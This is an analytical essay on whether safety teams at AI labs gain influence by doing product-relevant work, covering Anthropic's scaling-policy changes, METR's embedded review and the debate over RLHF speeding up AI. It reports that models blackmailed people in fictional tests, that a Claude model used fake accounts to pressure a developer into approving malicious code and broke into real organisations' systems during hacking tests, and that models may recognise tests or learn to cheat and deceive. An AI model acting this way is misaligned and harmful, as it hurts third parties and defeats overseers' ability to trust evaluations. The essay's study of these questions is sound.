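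Outsiders can't check whether alignment researchers would have far fewer staff and chips if their work hadn't also made Claude a better product, as a supporter of the usefulness argument could claim. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people work on safety or what share of its compute they get. Under the scaling policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is meant to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy sets no minimum. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share with the public. OpenAI's pledge contained a number that journalists could compare with what the Superalignment team received. Outsiders can't make that comparison at Anthropic, where we would most expect safety researchers to be well resourced.

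### The policy no longer promises to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, made the company's plans depend directly on safety tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. In a later version, from before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic still promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if the required safeguards weren't ready.

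Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but calls them "not hard commitments".

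The reasoning is coherent, and many people who worry about AI risk would accept it. But the change weakened the position of the staff who run the tests. Under the old rule, an evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a line could point to a promise to stop. Now the evaluator contributes to a cost-benefit argument that Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge. Nanda's "managed crises" depend on a threshold having definite consequences.

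The policy still makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, better chips and algorithms together amount to a ninefold increase in computing power in a normal year. Doubling the pace would make that an 81-fold increase.

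On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned public share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for faster progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The company can therefore say both that it has met the threshold and that no released model has, which leaves its executives considerable room to decide when the consequences begin.

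Like OpenAI, Anthropic reported slowing its reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company about to sell shares has strong reasons to keep releasing products, so the pause may well be costly. It is the best evidence that safety can override sales at Anthropic. But Amodei has worried about these risks for a decade, so he might have done the same if no alignment researcher had ever worked on Claude's training.

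Some of the company's safety staff remain dissatisfied. Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Safeguards Research in the same month that version 3.0 came out. Evan Hubinger stayed but publicly criticised the lack of a plan for superintelligence. He co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why* and is about as closely connected to production training as an alignment researcher could want, but he still can't be sure that the company will be ready in time.

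### Can researchers assess a model they helped to train?

Taking part in training makes alignment researchers better informed. An outside tester who saw Sonnet 4.5 pass the blackmail test might have accepted the result, but Kutasov and colleagues knew to discount it because Anthropic had trained the model on similar situations.

But the people who know most also have a stake in the answer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Samuel Bowman, the report's first author, and Hubinger, one of its two internal reviewers, also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. Karnofsky, another of the report's authors, is married to Anthropic's president. They may all have been scrupulous, but an assessor who has spent months improving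 a model's alignment will tend to find it plausible that the improvements worked.

The August 2026 Risk Report has the same difficulty. One step in its argument that the risk from misaligned models is low is that the particular training methods used probably didn't produce hidden and pervasive misalignment, which required Anthropic's researchers to judge their own company's training. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

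Training methods can also make alignment tests less reliable for everybody. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safe or taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. The question arose in practice that summer, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

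Newer Claude models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two disagreed about why. The improvement could have come from better training, or the models could have recognised that they were being tested. Alignment researchers would prefer the first explanation because they did the training, so it helps that someone else also tested the models.

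Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to all its production models since Opus 4.5, so it presumably used them on Mythos 5. Those methods reduced blackmail in the fictional tests to zero, but Mythos 5 still broke the rules in about a fifth of the institute's runs. Although the two tests measure different things, researchers wanted the training to carry over to situations it hadn't covered.

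Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had been more optimistic in May, when they found that training on reasons and principles generalized surprisingly well. They had also warned that they had no systematic evidence on how their methods would work in larger models, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other. It speaks well of Anthropic that one of its teams can publish criticism of work central to another team. Having separate teams check each other's claims restores some of the independence Anthropic loses by integrating alignment researchers into product training.

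### METR's staff inside the company

METR, the organisation that Beth Barnes runs, is an outside evaluator with no training methods of its own to defend. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). By then Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. The reviewers thought that low was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

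If they are right, the integrated alignment work isn't yet what keeps the risk low. Anthropic would have to rely on that work more as its models become more capable, before anyone has shown that it is good enough.

The review was fairly light because the reviewers had only the internal Risk Report to work from. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. On 5 November METR published two pieces based on deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk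 Report*.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Work on automated AI research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research |
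| METR's main conclusion | Risk probably low, but the report can't confidently rule out misalignment | Risk from the July models low, but they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

Deeper access let METR learn more, but it could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry if AI is speeding up AI research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including one that was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own conclusion, but readers have to take more of the reasoning on trust.

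Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants who audit a company face much stricter rules. Anthropic's scaling policy bars formal external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there, but it doesn't disqualify them for being friends with its staff.

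Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority, since it has only an agreement with the company it examines. But outside scrutiny has already helped uncover a break-in that Anthropic's own researchers had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three in which it had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had left out a set of transcripts, and only because they were assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, seven months old, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

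## What seeking useful work costs

When Anthropic's alignment researchers trained Claude not to blackmail people, they were fixing a fault in a product already on sale. Safety teams are small, so time spent fixing current products leaves less time for problems that no customer has noticed. Useful safety work may also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and it may affect the judgement of those who do it. A team could reasonably accept these drawbacks if it gained enough influence in return.

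### Research that companies have little reason to do

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to work out which kinds of safety research AI companies were likely to neglect. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They assigned each paper to whichever of 11 areas it fitted best.

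| Area of research | Papers | Forecast for companies' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, including RLHF and ways to supervise more capable models | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 | Some growth |
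| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Some growth |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some growth |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Little growth |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it) | 1 | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Little growth |

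The forecasts were based on whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it was unclear how those would affect the choice between areas. This is a large omission because Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers, funded that research for years before it had much practical use.

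In their analysis, usefulness alone wasn't enough to make an area attractive. They thought companies would value agents that cooperate well but would have less reason to prevent harm that several companies' agents cause together, because it is hard to tell which company is to blame. Model organisms looked even less attractive, because a company that builds a deceptive model to study it risks alarming headlines, new regulation and being accused in court of having known about the danger.

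Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to be selective within an area. In human feedback, they expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF, which bring benefits quickly, rather than debate, which might one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do. So companies could publish many papers on human feedback and still neglect how to supervise such systems, the problem OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve.

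The forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers let one copy of o3-mini learn to cheat on its training tasks and compared it with a normal copy. As training went on, the cheating copy became more deceptive about its use of tools, while the normal copy became less so. Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues had expected to continue such work, also published more of it. One likely reason for the change is that cheating had become a commercial problem by 2025, which made a method for studying it valuable.

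The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued that AGI might first appear as a group of cooperating agents rather than a single system, and that researchers had paid far less attention to this possibility. They all worked at Google DeepMind, so one company was at least thinking about the problem. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers still weren't training agents based on language models to deal with competing or hostile agents, and hadn't yet applied known techniques to frontier systems. By then companies were already selling products in which several agents work together.

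Safety by design also stayed small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 5 publications from the whole field that year on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, compared with 44 on a single interpretability method. It lists 22 on control, which fits the forecast of growth. These counts are rough, and one reader found made-up titles in another part of the list. Academics also neglect some of the topics that companies neglect. Of the 2,328 safety papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, a language model classified only 45 as multi-agent safety and 5 as model organisms.

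Counting papers is a poor way to measure what companies do, as a commenter on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* said. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that companies may keep research secret, especially on defences that attackers could study. In a later count, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a language model sorted the three companies' publications by title, and Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall steeply up to 2025. Readers then pointed out that the count had probably missed a separate website where Anthropic's alignment researchers publish much of their work.

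Commercial incentives can also discourage research on a product's visible faults. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 per cent of papers from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, and made-up facts. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales. But the figure for six leading universities, which had no chatbot sales to protect, was only 6 per cent, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Universities also lack data on how people use the products.

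Looking for useful work therefore harms some kinds of research more than others. A team that does so will probably study the problems that later show up in products, though perhaps late. It is more likely to miss alternatives to the way companies now build AI, and problems that nobody will blame on its company. Nanda allows for this. He thinks the safety community should do a lot of work that would help if AGI arrived very soon, but that some projects should aim for results five or more years away.

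### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

Useful safety work can also speed up the whole industry. RLHF is the main test case. Christiano argued about it in 2023 with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum for much of the debate about AI risk.

Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

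Habryka thought the damage was much greater. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw it as almost the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies, and guessed the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on a total that size.

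They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own contribution, so the two men's best-known figures measure different things.

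One source of the gap was disagreement over how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had already released two similar models, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, with only a modest difference between them. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations and made it easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained by imitation on good conversations would have done about as well.

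Habryka replied that RLHF gave a company much finer control over what a chatbot wouldn't say, and that offensive answers had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, he took it as evidence for his view, because Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, though that was a guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF didn't have some of its faults.

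OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT don't settle whether Habryka is right. Contractors clearly preferred the full method to imitation alone, but they mostly judged answers to ordinary customer requests, and Habryka's argument is about how a chatbot behaves when millions of people try to provoke it.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano was sure others would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka didn't count Anthropic either, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wanted to see an RLHF team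 at a company with no connection to Christiano's circle.

Habryka also remembered RLHF researchers making two claims that are hard to reconcile. They said the work wouldn't matter much commercially, since otherwise people trying to make AI more capable would already be doing it, and that it probably wouldn't happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that the value was in doing it early enough to start on the next problem.

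The argument that useful safety work brings influence has the same tension. A team has leverage only if its company couldn't easily get the work from someone else. But if nobody else would have done the work soon, the team has brought forward a better product and the investment that follows. Work that others would have done within months accelerates little and gives the team no leverage. Companies overlook good opportunities, as Nanda points out, so safety teams are more likely to add something, which increases both their leverage and the acceleration they cause.

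Christiano had other reasons for not worrying. He compared avoiding work that makes AI do what people want to opposing a better tax code in order to keep taxes painful, so that the public resists new ones. He also expected that holding back would make people underestimate AI for longer and lead to a more abrupt jump later. But he conceded that RLHF had been less of a stepping stone than he had hoped. Follow-up methods such as debate needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else until those models arrived.

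Even by Habryka's figures, the most commercially successful method from safety researchers brought powerful AI forward by a few months at most. Most safety work will speed it up far less. For example, investors are very unlikely to put billions into Google because its probes catch hackers at low cost. The larger downside of a typical project is probably the research it displaces.

### Learning to think like the company

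Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research still thinks that taking a lab's point of view was healthy for him and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, and the exercise improved the two men's proposals. But the same habit is the source of his worry about being biased towards what weak influence can achieve. Someone who keeps asking what a company would accept will gradually stop proposing that it hold back a dangerous model, because the answer is always no. The bias is hard to notice because each proposal they drop really was impractical at the time.

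The pressure is presumably stronger for people who work inside a lab. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different perspective from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. He advised anyone who finds this at least as hard as he does not to join a lab with little interest in safety. Google DeepMind's leaders are more sympathetic to safety than that, but people also more easily adopt the views of colleagues they like and mostly agree with.

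This evidence comes from two people's descriptions of themselves, and there are counterexamples. Evan Hubinger publicly criticised Anthropic even though he had helped to develop its production training. Researchers who do useful work can evidently keep their independence, though nobody can count the objections that others no longer think of raising.

### Do safety teams mostly improve a lab's reputation?

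Some critics think safety teams do more for a lab's image than for its safety. They argue that a lab can cite its alignment research when it recruits idealistic engineers or opposes stricter laws, while its leaders carry on as before. OpenAI's announcement of the Superalignment team shows how this could work, since it brought the company attention and job applicants whether or not the team received the chips it was promised.

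Product-relevant safety work may be especially good for a company's image. Delaney and colleagues wrote that a good safety reputation helps attract talent and customers, and that customers and the media notice measures such as content filters more than research on model organisms. A chatbot that has stopped insulting people seems safer to its users, but they can't tell from its politeness whether a later model might deceive its developers.

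In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The report supports the critics' claim that a lab can have a relatively good reputation while its promises get weaker. It doesn't show that safety teams made the weakening easier, and the promises might have been even weaker without those teams.

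One commenter on *How much of AI labs research is safety* argued that the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams at all. They thought that nothing the teams do could prevent human extinction, and that without them it would be easier to lobby for shutting the companies down. The argument depends on the research being worthless. If it has even modest value, that value must be weighed against the chance that a lab without a safety team would be shut down, and the industry's history doesn't suggest that chance is high.

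Defenders of joining such teams say that even a ceremonial job lets safety staff see what the company is doing, talk every day to the people building its models, leave a written record of their concerns, and blow the whistle if something goes badly wrong. Critics answer that these benefits are imaginary unless somebody speaks up. By 2026 several people at OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, which makes this part of the critics' case weaker than it was in 2023.

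### Nanda's test and what it misses

Nanda responds to the worry about acceleration by asking whether a project advances safety more than general ability. By that test, work that advances both a lot might be excellent.

The test is hard to apply because more capable models often get better safety scores anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated closely with capability and training compute, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposed defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

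Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the last one on an honesty test. If models of its general ability usually score 8 points higher without any special effort, only the other 2 points are evidence that the safety team's method worked. A team that credits its method with all 10 may be sincerely mistaken.

Anthropic's training on ethical advice seems to pass this test because it nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots and there is no obvious reason it would make Claude better at programming or science. InstructGPT passes at least partly, since it made things up less often than GPT-3 but did worse on several academic tests.

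Yet Habryka blamed RLHF for a $10 billion acceleration. A test that compares models' scores will miss this kind of harm, because the money came from people who enjoyed using the product, not from any gain in the model's underlying ability. A better version of Nanda's test would also estimate how much revenue and investment the work is likely to attract. That is difficult to forecast, and few people predicted ChatGPT's success, but it is the question on which Christiano and Habryka disagreed most.

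### When the influence is small

A team puts effort into useful work first, whereas any influence comes later and a reorganisation can take it away. Even when the company rewards the team, the trade can be worse than it looks.

Suppose a team of 20 works only on long-term problems and moves 10 people to work that improves the product. The other 10 must become twice as productive for the team to do as much long-term research as before. If only 4 people move, the remaining 16 must become 25 per cent more productive. Extra chips might raise productivity that much, particularly for a team that has very few, but a team can't count on getting them. Jan Leike helped lead the work on InstructGPT, yet OpenAI reportedly turned down requests for compute from the Superalignment team he later co-led.

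This leaves out the direct value of the product work, which is the only reason to do it when it brings little influence. That reason is strong for the fix to Claude's blackmail, because the method took few resources and might also help with later models. It is weaker for work that product engineers were about to do anyway, since the safety team would gain no leverage and add little safety by doing it first.

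A team with little influence might also gain more from research that its company has no commercial reason to fund. Model organisms can supply the evidence of danger that Shlegeris hopes will persuade doubtful leaders. Delaney and colleagues imagined executives who worried about model organisms because a convincing demonstration of deception is hard to ignore. Christiano also wanted researchers to create small examples of the failures they feared.

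Such work can speed up AI development too. In the discussion of Christiano's defence, one critic imagined researchers trying to build an agent that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer. To make the example realistic, they might have to train the agent to explore its surroundings and combine what it learns. If that worked, they would also have shown other developers how to build a more capable agent.
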